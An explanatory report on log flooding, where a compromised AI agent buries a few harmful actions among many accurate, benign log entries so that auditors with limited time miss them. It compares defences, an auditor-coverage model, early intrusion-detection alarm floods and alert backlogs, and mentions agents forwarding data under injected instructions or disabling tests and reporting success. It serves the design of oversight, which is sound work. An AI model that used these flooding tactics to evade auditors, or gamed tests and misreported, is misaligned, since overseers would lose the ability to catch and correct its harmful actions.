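# Log flooding by compromised AI agents and the limits of auditor attention

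## Agent logs and how they are audited

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. Organisations that run agents keep logs of what the agents do and rely on auditors to read those logs and notice harm. An agent can hide a few harmful actions among so many harmless ones that the auditor never reaches the harmful ones or passes over them, even though every record is complete and unaltered. This is called log flooding. How well it works depends on what the log holds, who reads it and how much of it they can read.

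### What an agent's log holds

An agent can answer questions as a chatbot does, but it can also write and run code, manage files and finish tasks that span several applications, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) says that coding agents first appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. It cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications had reached an annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025.

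*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes the loop in which an agent runs. A control program, the harness, gives the model the user's request and the history of the run so far. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the model decides that the task is complete. Suppose a user asks for a bank transfer whose details are somewhere in the mailbox. The agent may search the mailbox, open three messages and look up an account number before it calls the transfer tool, so five of its six calls only gather information.

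Each step can leave a log entry, the record of one event such as a tool call, a message, a file change or a piece of reasoning. The entries of one run, in order, form its trace. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents' errors, treats the trace as a sequence of reasoning, actions and observations, where an observation is whatever comes back after an action. The agent picks its next action $a_{t+1}$ in the light of the goal $g$ and the trace up to that point, $\tau_{\leq t}$:

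$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

Here $\pi$, the agent's policy, gives the probability of each possible next action. Each action depends on the history before it, so an auditor who wants to know why an agent made a payment at step 40 may have to read the previous 39 steps.

Log entries vary widely in what they contain. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, includes the tool's name, the call's arguments and result, the model's input and output messages, and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model used for reasoning. In one of its examples, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with the argument "Paris", and the tool returns rain and 57°F. But much of this is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a record of an agent's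 run to include the names of the operation and the model's provider, while the text of the messages, which may include personal data, is opt-in. A firm that records only the minimum will know that an agent ran but little about what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data returned, so nobody can work out afterwards what the agent looked up.

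Reasoning is the least complete part of the record. The logging scheme in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) stores the agent's operations and their outcomes separately from its reasoning, plans and reflections. The logs in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) contained file changes and terminal activity but no complete record of private reasoning. Where stated reasoning exists, it is the agent's own account, and an agent with something to hide has good reason to make that account unremarkable.

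It also matters who writes an entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one such email shows the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, which looks like approval. The mail gateway's log confirms the delivery, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions, has no record of one for this email. An auditor who saw only the agent's log could easily have passed the email. Zhao therefore wants auditors to check an agent's log against a record that the agent does not write, because an unaltered log can still lack events. An agent that floods its log can hide an event without omitting it.

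### Who reads it, and when

Some readers review an agent's actions before they take effect. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is sensible for long tasks, but it works only when the user can see that something is going wrong.

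Software can also check actions before they run. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, scans the arguments of each call, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, though this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has studied the rules. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an AI classifier to allow or block actions, but only a small share of actions reach it because lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments) already cover many of the others. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a gate that also sends only some pending actions to an AI auditor. Its starting rule selects every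 action that could change something or send information out, and later rounds revise the rule to catch more harmful runs with fewer tokens.

Most people who read agent logs after the fact are not looking for wrongdoing. Developers use traces to reproduce failures, and evaluators use them to score an agent's performance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a trace can be complete for those purposes but inadequate for holding someone accountable for an action. It may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data.

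The auditor is the person, team or AI system that reads log entries to find harmful actions. Nian and colleagues use "auditing" to mean reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, and they name five conditions that a system must meet before anyone can do this properly. An auditor who reads the log afterwards has the whole trace to work with, whereas a gate has only the pending action and what came before it. However, the auditor is then too late to stop a harmful action, such as a payment, that has already gone through.

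Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

Recording agents' actions is easier than reviewing them. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, one agent with several tools may produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of other agents run alongside it. The auditor has a review budget, which is the number of entries they can read, or the time or computation they can spend reading, in a given period.

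### What a tamper-evident log guarantees

A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to its entries. Append-only storage, the simpler protection, accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. Hash-chaining uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, to reveal changes, because any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In the design that *AuditWeave* (2026) describes, each entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own, which is computed from its content, its position and the previous hash. If someone alters, inserts, removes or reorders an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match, and anyone who recomputes the chain can find the break. A privileged insider could still rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, lets operators store the latest hash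 outside the system for comparison. These protections keep a correctly recorded entry from being changed unnoticed, but they don't ensure that the entry is worth reading or show whether anyone has read it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, say that a malicious client "could insert garbage" and that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. Harmful actions recorded in such a log would also go undetected.

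Recording an event in a log does not ensure that anyone notices it, even at a company that knows these systems well. Web browsers and other programs rely on certificates to confirm which server they are talking to. The authorities that issue certificates can enter them in public append-only logs, where the owner of an address can look for any it did not request. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority, Fina CA, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, and entered them in the logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a service that alerts customers to wrongly issued certificates, yet it learned of these only in September 2025, from outsiders. Its alerts had failed to cover certificates for numerical addresses, and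 it had left alerts off for some of its domains because of the noise. Its filtering was also too weak, and it managed too many names and certificates to keep up with manual review.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, which Fina said it had issued for internal tests. Nobody had tried to hide them, but the ordinary volume of log entries was enough to keep them unnoticed for a year and a half. The logs preserved the evidence, as intended, until someone looked.

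### Compromised agents and consequential actions

A compromised agent acts against the interests of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. An outsider may have hijacked the agent. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing hidden instructions and follow them, forwarding confidential contracts to a stranger. The agent may also pursue an aim of its own, as when a coding agent switches off the tests that its program keeps failing and reports success. The difference is not very important to an auditor, because the log records the harmful actions in both cases.

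A consequential action changes something outside the agent, such as paying an invoice or deleting a customer database. Reading the invoice or drafting a plan to delete the database is not consequential. Nearly all consequential actions are legitimate, and many are the reason for having the agent, so an auditor cannot treat an action as suspicious just because it is consequential.

Consequential actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic had a limited view of the systems its customers had built around the model. The 0.8% also excludes consequential actions that can be reversed, such as granting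 a permission that the agent should not have granted but an administrator can revoke.

### Coverage, sensitivity and a running example

Two quantities determine how likely an auditor is to catch a harmful action. Coverage is the share of the relevant entries that the auditor examines. Sensitivity is the chance that an auditor who examines a harmful entry recognises it as harmful. The chance of catching one harmful action is their product:

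$$P(\text{catch}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

An auditor who reads 20 of a day's 80 payments has a coverage of 25%. If she recognises 60% of the harmful payments she reads, her chance of catching a particular harmful payment is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. Even if she recognised every harmful payment she read, the chance would rise only to 25%. This calculation assumes that the harmful payment is as likely as any other to be among the 20. If she always reads the largest payments first, an agent that steals in small amounts is much less likely to be caught than the 15% figure suggests.

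Auditors' sensitivity to sabotage is easy to overestimate. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors identified the sabotage's main mechanism only about a quarter of the time.

This report uses a hypothetical firm to compare defences on the same figures. The firm runs 200 agents and keeps a complete, tamper-evident log of everything they do.

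| Quantity | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Log entries before any flood | 50,000 |
| Consequential actions among those entries | 1,000 (about five per agent) |
| Entries the auditor can read | 500 |
| Harmful actions, all by one compromised agent | 5 |
| Benign entries that a flood adds | 450,000 |

All five harmful actions are among the 1,000 consequential ones. An ordinary agent at this firm also takes five consequential actions a day, so counting them would not single out the compromised agent. Consequential actions make up 2% of the log before the flood. Irreversible calls, a narrower category, made up a somewhat smaller share of Anthropic's sample, 0.8%, as one would expect. The flood adds 450,000 benign filler entries, none of them consequential in the basic version of the example. The 1,000 consequential actions remain in the log, and the auditor can still read 500 entries.

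## What log flooding is and what it is not

An auditor can miss a harmful action for many reasons. The term log flooding applies when three conditions hold:

- The entries are true: each one records something that happened.
- The record is intact: it holds everything it should, and nobody has altered or deleted any of it.
- Added material lowers the chance that the auditor catches a harmful action.

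The condition about detection compares two logs. Let $L$ be the log that the same work would have produced without the extra material, and let $F$ be the filler. For an auditor with a fixed review budget and method, $F$ floods $L$ if

$$P(\text{catch} \mid L \cup F) < P(\text{catch} \mid L)$$

At the hypothetical firm, an auditor who picks 500 of the 50,000 entries at random has a 1% chance of reading any particular harmful action. Adding 450,000 filler entries lowers that chance to 0.1%. If she first filters the log for consequential actions, she has 1,000 entries to choose from with or without the filler, and she reads half of them. Whether a log is flooded therefore depends on how the auditor searches it, not only on its size. Filler can also be consequential, such as a long series of harmless permission changes, and filtering then protects her less.

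An entry counts as true if the event happened as recorded. If an agent writes in its stated reasoning that it is checking invoices for duplicates while it is doing something else, the entry is still true because the agent did write that. The misleading explanation is deception, which may take only one sentence, whereas flooding works through volume and can use filler that is entirely accurate.

### Three forms of flood

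In the simplest form of log flooding, the agent takes more harmless steps than its task needs, such as rereading files, repeating searches or rechecking its work. An auditor who reads a fixed number of entries then sees a smaller share of the log. Careful, uncompromised agents also take steps like these, so no single filler entry looks suspicious.

An agent can also surround a few actions with a lot of text, such as long plans, explanations and tool results. The number of entries may hardly change, but an auditor with a fixed amount of time gets through fewer of them. An auditor who reads everything may still miss the important line, which lowers sensitivity. AI auditors have a similar problem because longer traces cost more to process. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* penalizes this cost when it scores a set of audit rules.

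Finally, an agent may hand work to sub-agents, each of which produces its own trace. The harmful action may be in one trace and the instruction that led to it in another. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. Their example log is incomplete because it shows Agent B's call but not that Agent A started the task. In a flood, the log would contain every step, but the auditor would have to find those steps among the traces of many other sub-agents.

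### Other ways to hide an action

Several other methods of concealment resemble flooding but fail at least one of the conditions.

| Method | Are the entries true? | Is the record intact? | Can one entry reveal the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log flooding | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor reads and recognises it |
| Deleting or altering entries | Not if altered | No | Not once it is gone or changed |
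| Forging entries | No | No | Possibly, among the false ones |
| Filling storage until entries are lost | Yes | No | Not if that entry is lost |
| Omitting fields | Yes, as far as they go | No | Often not |
| Splitting a plan into innocent steps | Yes | Yes | No |

Deleting a log entry is often easier than burying it, so an agent that can delete entries has little reason to flood the log. Most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends letting only the agent's control program write to the log and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. Flooding still works when the log is protected from deletion. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a design in which agents send their events to an isolated store and cannot read or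 change earlier entries. A malicious agent can still try to make its trace look clean as it adds new events.

The difference also applies to software that searches logs automatically. *NLLog* (2026) presents a program that looks for unusual sessions in system logs. The program assumes the logging is trustworthy and does not defend against anyone who modifies entries, invents them or stops the system from recording. It is vulnerable to flooding even when that assumption holds. It represents a session by a weighted average of its lines, so enough ordinary lines can make a session with a few strange ones look normal.

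An auditor with unlimited time could always find the harmful entry in a flooded log, but more reading does not help when the log is missing information. The system may lose entries if an agent fills its storage or sends events faster than it can record them. Entries may also omit fields that an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds.

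Splitting a plan into steps is the tactic most similar to flooding, since the entries are true and the log is complete. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent needed every logged action. If an agent hides a theft among 10,000 file searches, it could have committed the theft without them. But if it steals a password by listing files, reading one, summarising it and sending the summary to a stranger as a "report", the theft depends on every step.

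*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a set of test cases for detecting attacks that span many sessions with an agent. Its 26 attack types include "Benign Flood + Needle" and, separately, the mosaic attack, in which hundreds of harmless questions together reveal something sensitive. The cases concern messages sent to agents rather than entries written by them, but they show why the two problems need different remedies. In one version of the test, 109 attack messages are scattered among about 1,200, and an AI judge that saw one session at a time flagged all 26 attacks, so reading the right session was enough to detect each attack. For the other version, a model reworded the flagged sessions until, in 12 of the 26 attacks, no single session broke the agent's rules. The judge has to connect sessions to detect those 12, so reading more sessions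 one at a time would not help.

An agent can combine the two methods by scattering the steps of a split plan through a flood. It can also manipulate the auditor by addressing them directly, which needs only one message. Azarafrooz describes an attacker who adds a last session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised drill.

### Floods that nobody intended

An honest agent that logs too much has no harm of its own to hide, but it can make a compromised agent that shares its log harder to catch. If the firm's 199 honest agents all doubled their output, an auditor reading 500 random entries would see about 0.5% of the log instead of 1%, even if the compromised agent added no extra entries.

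A developer can have the same effect by leaving detailed logging switched on. MITRE's *CWE-779*, a 2009 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that log too much. Detailed logs help developers look for faults, but in a live system they can keep administrators from noticing anything abnormal and help an attacker go undetected. The entry lists "Hide Activities" among the consequences, although the weakness exists whether or not anyone exploits it. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as low, but that rating is for software in general, where an attacker usually has to find a way to make the program log more, whereas an agent can add to its logs just by taking more actions.

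MITRE suggests replacing repeated messages with periodic summaries, limiting the size of the log file and reducing the level of detail before release. These are sensible fixes for carelessly configured logging, but they would be less effective against an agent that varies its filler. A limit on file size may also cause the firm to lose entries it needs.

A compromised agent may flood its log by accident. Suppose an outsider hijacks an agent and has it forward one contract, and the agent later gets stuck and retries a broken search 20,000 times. The retries help hide the forwarding, though nobody planned them.

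Intent could be part of the definition because it affects how a firm responds. A firm would correct a careless developer's settings but shut down a hijacked agent, and a deliberate flooder may change its methods when the firm changes its defences, while a stuck search will not. However, an auditor can rarely establish intent from a log, especially when the only evidence is the agent's own account of its reasoning. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), a study of how organisations disclose information, distinguishes strategic from inadvertent opacity. Either can prevent outsiders from working out what an organisation did.

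Defining log flooding by its effect is more useful than defining it by its purpose, because the firm can then respond before it has settled the question of motive. Flooding is an attack when an agent, or whoever controls it, does it to hide something. An average agent at the firm writes 250 entries a day, and one that suddenly writes several thousand deserves a look whatever its motive. But leaving purpose out of the definition makes it harder to say which material is extra. The auditor has to compare the agent with others doing similar work, and the comparison will be rough because some tasks need far more steps than others.

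### Does a complete log make an agent accountable?

A complete and intact log does not guarantee that an agent is accountable. Stohl and colleagues argue more generally that making a great deal of information visible can reduce transparency, and a flooded log is a good example. In their account, information is visible when someone has recorded and stored it, its owner has approved its release, and others can access it. They add that access depends partly on how much effort it takes to find and interpret the information.

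Nian and colleagues give a detailed account of what a log must provide. They define auditability as the property of a system that makes accountability possible, and they argue that no agent system can be accountable without it. An audit, as they describe it, should produce a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is whether it complied with policy, $r$ is who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection on the evidence. Each part needs its own condition. The table lists these conditions alongside the effect of adding 450,000 harmless entries, all recorded as fully as the rest.

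| Condition | What it requires | Effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The log contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them | No action or detail disappears |
| Lifecycle coverage | The log shows the stages around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers | No stage disappears |
| Policy checkability | The log holds the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed each rule | The fields are still there |
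| Responsibility attribution | An auditor can trace an action back to whoever started it | Every link is still there |
| Evidence integrity | The log has protection against alteration, ranging from none to digital signatures | The signatures remain valid |

A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven measures of these conditions. None of the seven counts the time it takes to read the log, so a flooded log can pass them all. Filler can even improve some of the scores. One measure is the action coverage rate:

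$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{policy-relevant actions that appear in the log}}{\text{all policy-relevant actions}}$$

Tool calls, file operations and database queries can all count as policy-relevant actions. Suppose a log is missing 10 of 100 such actions, so it records 90% of them. If the agent then makes 900 harmless tool calls and the log records them all, the share recorded rises to 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The log would now pass a 95% threshold, although the same 10 actions are still missing.

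Nian and colleagues use two measures of time, but neither includes the time an auditor spends reading the log. They treat both as diagnostic, so a high value on either does not make a system unauditable. Verification cost is the time a computer needs to confirm, by checking hashes and signatures, that nobody has altered the log. Audit detection latency is the time from a violation to the earliest moment at which someone could establish it from the log. If the log records a forbidden payment immediately and in full, the latency is close to zero even if nobody opens the log for a year.

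They could reply that many rules can be checked without anyone reading the log. A program can check every entry against a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval", and filler will not hide a violation from it. This is a good answer for harms that a firm can describe in advance in terms of recorded fields. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to such rules and leave open how to check others, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. A payment may also have the right approval and go to a known supplier, but for work the supplier never did. To recognise that, someone has to read the invoice and perhaps much of the trace.

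The damage a flood does also depends on how the audit begins. In the main example that Nian and colleagues use, an agent sends an email and the recipient complains the next day that it disclosed private information. The auditor knows which email to look for, so a complete log is very valuable and 450,000 other entries are a nuisance at most. When nobody complains, the auditor has to find the harmful action before she can ask who was responsible for it, and a flood makes that action harder to find. The five conditions describe what a log allows an auditor to establish, but whether she establishes it also depends on her review budget, which is not a property of the log.

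### Untraceable actions and overwhelmed reviewers

Security guidance on agents treats the two halves of this problem separately. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community that publishes widely used software security advice, lists 17 threats to agent-based systems. One of them, "Repudiation & Untraceability", covers actions that nobody can trace or account for because of insufficient logging or opaque decisions. In the guide's examples, an attacker causes a financial system to record transactions incompletely, or triggers actions that leave little trace. The recommended defences include comprehensive logging, additional metadata, real-time monitoring and signed, unalterable logs. These are reasonable defences against missing or altered records, but nothing is missing from a flooded log, and more comprehensive logging may give the auditor more to read.

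In "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", attackers exploit reviewers' limited attention by sending them too many requests, or putting them under artificial time pressure, until they approve things without proper scrutiny. OWASP advises firms to rank requests by risk, approve low-risk ones automatically, limit notifications, summarise decisions and share the work among reviewers. The guide is about people who approve actions before they happen. A reviewer with 300 requests waiting knows that the queue is long, but someone who inspects a sample of old log entries may not notice that the log has grown tenfold.

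Other entries in the guide describe threats similar to log flooding. Groups of rogue agents may issue so many tasks that they exhaust computing resources, and an attacker may keep security agents so busy with urgent work that they fail to process real threats. Both flood other systems with work. The guide has no entry for an agent that hides an action in a complete and accurate log, though some of its advice on human reviewers, particularly ranking by risk, could also apply to people who read logs.

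### False alarms in 2001

Network security faced a similar problem in March 2001, when a tool called Stick became known. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic matches a signature, the pattern of a known attack. Stick used the public signatures of Snort, a popular free system, to produce traffic that would set off Snort's alarms. Cortez (2001), who wrote the tool, reported about 250 alarms a second in *Re: Stick DOS*, a message to a security mailing list. Snort used all of its computer's processing power and began to miss traffic, while RealSecure, a commercial product, failed within two seconds.

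Cortez designed Stick as a stress test and planned to hold back its release so that vendors could prepare. In *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*, security curmudgeon (2001) reposted a news report that called the developers malicious, and objected that they had shared the tool only with vendors. In the same report, RealSecure's maker, which had already produced two fixes, pointed out that the attacker's bandwidth limited the size of the flood.

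Around the same time, Patton, Yurcik and Doss, in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, described a subtler version called "squealing", after Snort's pig logo. They built a tool that could imitate almost all of Snort's several hundred signatures, but did not release it. They thought a competent administrator would recognise an attack by Stick, which was mainly useful for disabling a detector, whereas squealing was meant to mislead the people who relied on the detector. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among false alarms, make an innocent party look guilty or discredit the detector's evidence. The attacker could also repeat a harmless activity until administrators learned to ignore its alarm, then use that activity for a real attack. Patton and colleagues compared this to the boy who cried wolf, and concluded that the main weakness of such detectors was their inability to suppress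 false alarms.

Tedesco and Aickelin's *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* lists three possible effects of a flood of alarms. The detector may run out of storage and stop recording. Alarms may arrive faster than the detector can handle them, so that it loses some or stops working. Or the analyst may receive so many false alarms that she can no longer pick out the real ones. Only the third effect has a counterpart in log flooding, because the first two leave the record incomplete.

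Defenders responded by checking whether an alarm was plausible. Most internet traffic travels over connections that two computers must first agree to open. Version 1.8 of Snort tracked these connections and ignored traffic outside them. An attacker then had to send at least three messages instead of one and find a computer inside the network that would answer. This did not work for every alarm, since some real attacks need only a single message and some kinds of traffic do not use connections. Patton and colleagues also proposed changing the matching method at random, so that an attacker who knew the signatures could not be sure of setting off an alarm.

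Tedesco and Aickelin instead limited the number of alarms with a token bucket, which gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each alarm uses up a token, and the detector drops any alarm that arrives when the bucket is empty. In a test on recorded traffic containing 587,482 attack packets sent within 80 seconds, their detector produced 300,299 alarms and 472 megabytes of data without the limit. With one token a second and a maximum of ten, it produced 109 alarms and 172 kilobytes. An analyst could easily read 109 alarms, but a genuine attack of the same type during the flood would probably have gone unreported.

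To avoid losing so much, they proposed storing a run of similar alarms as one alarm with a count. They calculated that this would take about 755 kilobytes, including the time of each repeat. An analyst could still open the full list. The saving depends on the alarms being very similar.

### What changes when the entries are true

The alarms in 2001 reported attacks that were not taking place, so a detector could discard many of them by checking what had happened on the network. An agent's filler passes such a check because the agent really did read the file or run the search. Filler also doesn't have to resemble an attack. An analyst facing 250 alarms a second knows that something is wrong, but may see nothing concerning in a log full of ordinary searches.

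An alarm flood also depended on knowledge of the detector. In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer ran Snot, a tool similar to Stick, with the signatures of a newer version of Snort. It set off the right alarm for only 528 of the 1,212 signatures. An agent doesn't need signatures to produce harmless entries, although it could choose better filler if it knew how the auditor worked.

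The early remedies are harder to apply to agents' logs. A detector can drop surplus alarms, but a firm that drops surplus log entries no longer has a complete log and may lose the entry that matters. Grouping repeated entries still helps when an agent runs the same search 20,000 times, but it helps less when a language model writes each entry differently. A program that groups loosely enough to merge those entries might also merge one that records a harmful action.

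The firm has one advantage over the defenders of 2001. Stick was difficult to block because it sent its traffic from invented addresses. An agent works under an identity the firm has given it, using tools and computing power the firm provides, so a firm that notices a flood can find out which agent is responsible and restrict what it does.

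## Why producing records is cheaper than reading them

Log flooding works when an agent can add an entry to the log with less effort than someone needs to read it. The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

### Four premises

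The case that flooding defeats auditors rests on four premises:

1. An entry costs the agent little to produce.
2. Every entry costs the auditor something to read.
3. The review budget stays the same in the short run.
4. The auditor cannot tell harmful entries from filler without reading them.

Let $B$ be the review budget, $c$ the cost of reading one entry, $N$ the number of entries before the flood and $F$ the number of filler entries. The auditor can read $B/c$ entries. If she cannot tell which ones matter, she can do no better than pick them blindly, so when the log is too long to read in full

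$$\text{coverage} = \frac{B}{c\,(N+F)}$$

The chance of catching a harmful action therefore falls as the log grows, even if the auditor reads her last entry as carefully as her first. At the hypothetical firm, where $B/c$ is 500, she would have to read 5,000 entries a day to have the same chance as before the flood.

All four premises are open to objection. An agent's steps use tokens, and 450,000 extra steps make a large bill. The agent's owner pays it, so it deters a compromised agent only if the owner notices it or has capped the agent's spending.

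Firms can also shorten log entries so they take less work to read. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a system that kept only the time and message of each entry, which cut the log text its model had to read by about 80%. An auditor with 80% less to read per entry could read five times as many entries, but if an agent wrote ten times as many, she would still read a smaller share of them than before. Nobody was trying to hide anything in those test logs, but the fields discarded from a compromised agent's log might include the recipient of a payment.

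*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm's owner who jointly chooses how much AI to run and how intensively to verify its work. Verification of intensity $s$ costs $\kappa_s s^2/2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. Owners in the model do not necessarily buy too little verification, but actual firms may plan less well. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking what the AI produces, so the queue moves to the reviewers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the gap between automation and verification costs to widen, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while human time limits how far verification costs can fall.

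That limit applies to people. A firm cannot train 50 more auditors by the afternoon, but it can rent more AI auditors within minutes if it has the money. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's automated monitor read tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents in five months, and the latest version reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. Assuming a fixed reviewing capacity is therefore reasonable for a human team over a day or a week, but much less so for AI auditors.

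The fourth premise is too strong. An auditor can often learn something from an entry's type, which is how the firm's auditor narrows 50,000 entries to 1,000 consequential ones. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* measured what such sorting saves and what it misses. When an AI auditor examined every action, it used 47,800 tokens per run and detected 81.5% of harmful runs. When rules chose which actions it examined, it used 14,600 tokens and detected 72.8%, and its false alarms fell from 11.8% to 5.9% of harmless runs. Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the rule-based audit missed, and in five of these the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of the skipped actions were mouse clicks that the log identified by a number instead of the text on the button. None of these agents was trying to evade the rules, so a deliberate attacker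 would probably escape detection more often.

The main countermeasures challenge different parts of the argument.

| Countermeasure | Premise it attacks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Entries are cheap to produce | A cap limits the filler however little each entry costs |
| Records designed for review | Every entry is costly to read | The auditor can judge an entry faster, or skip whole classes of entries |
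| AI auditors | The review budget is fixed | The firm can buy more reading at short notice |
| Ranking by anomaly or risk | Harmful entries look like filler until someone reads them | A program picks out the entries most worth reading |
| Random sampling | None | Coverage stays low, but the agent cannot predict which entries the auditor will read |

### How a backlog grows

The coverage formula suits an auditor who reads only part of a log. Other teams have to review everything, such as security analysts who must look at every alert. For them, a flood creates a backlog, which queueing theory describes.

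Suppose alerts arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour and the team can handle $\mu$ an hour. If $A_t$ alerts arrive in hour $t$ and the team has time for $Z_t$, the backlog $b_t$ at the end of that hour is roughly

$$b_t = \max(0,\; b_{t-1} + A_t - Z_t)$$

What happens in the long run depends on the ratio of the two rates, $\rho = \lambda/\mu$. When $\rho$ is below one, the team has some spare time and eventually catches up after a busy spell. A queue still forms, because alerts arrive unevenly and analysts cannot save up the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one. If alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, the average number waiting is

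$$\frac{\rho^2}{2(1-\rho)}$$

This is about 4 alerts when $\rho$ is 0.9, 49 when it is 0.99 and 499 when it is 0.999. A little extra work can therefore greatly increase this number for a team that looks fully and efficiently occupied.

Once $\rho$ passes one, the team has no spare time to catch up, and the backlog grows by an average of $\lambda - \mu$ every hour. A team that handles 100 alerts an hour and receives 110 will be 240 behind after a day and 1,680 behind after a week. Reviewing alerts in a better order would help the team reach the important ones sooner, but the backlog would keep growing until fewer alerts arrived or the team added analysts.

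### An alert centre under attack

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem at an alert centre of the US Army Research Lab. An average of 1,919 alerts arrived each hour and the analysts could inspect 1,920, so $\rho$ was 0.9995. The centre deliberately kept the two numbers close to avoid leaving analysts idle. The formula above gives an average of about 960 alerts waiting, which is not far from the centre's normal level of 1,175, or a wait of about an hour. The centre considered a wait of more than four hours, or 4,350 alerts, unacceptable.

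The centre had a reserve of 28,800 inspections per fortnight for surges. The reserve drew on managers' time, on-call staff and the 20% of analysts' shifts not normally spent on alerts. About 645,000 alerts arrived in a normal fortnight, so the reserve could absorb an increase of only about 4.5%.

Earlier work had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to decide when the centre should use its reserve. Shah and colleagues trained a simulated attacker the same way. The attacker could send extra alerts at any time, up to a total limit, and could observe both the backlog and the remaining reserve. They ran each version of the attack 500 times.

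An attacker with the same budget as the defender and a daily limit never pushed the average wait beyond two hours. Without the daily limit, it sent everything in the first few hours, but the wait still stayed under two hours 97% of the time and never reached three. Even under a daily limit, an attacker whose alerts outnumbered the defender's extra inspections by 10% exhausted that reserve before the fortnight ended, and the wait exceeded four hours in 22% of all hours. Shah and colleagues then found an attack that exploited an assumption in the defender's model, and retraining the defender against that attack fixed the weakness.

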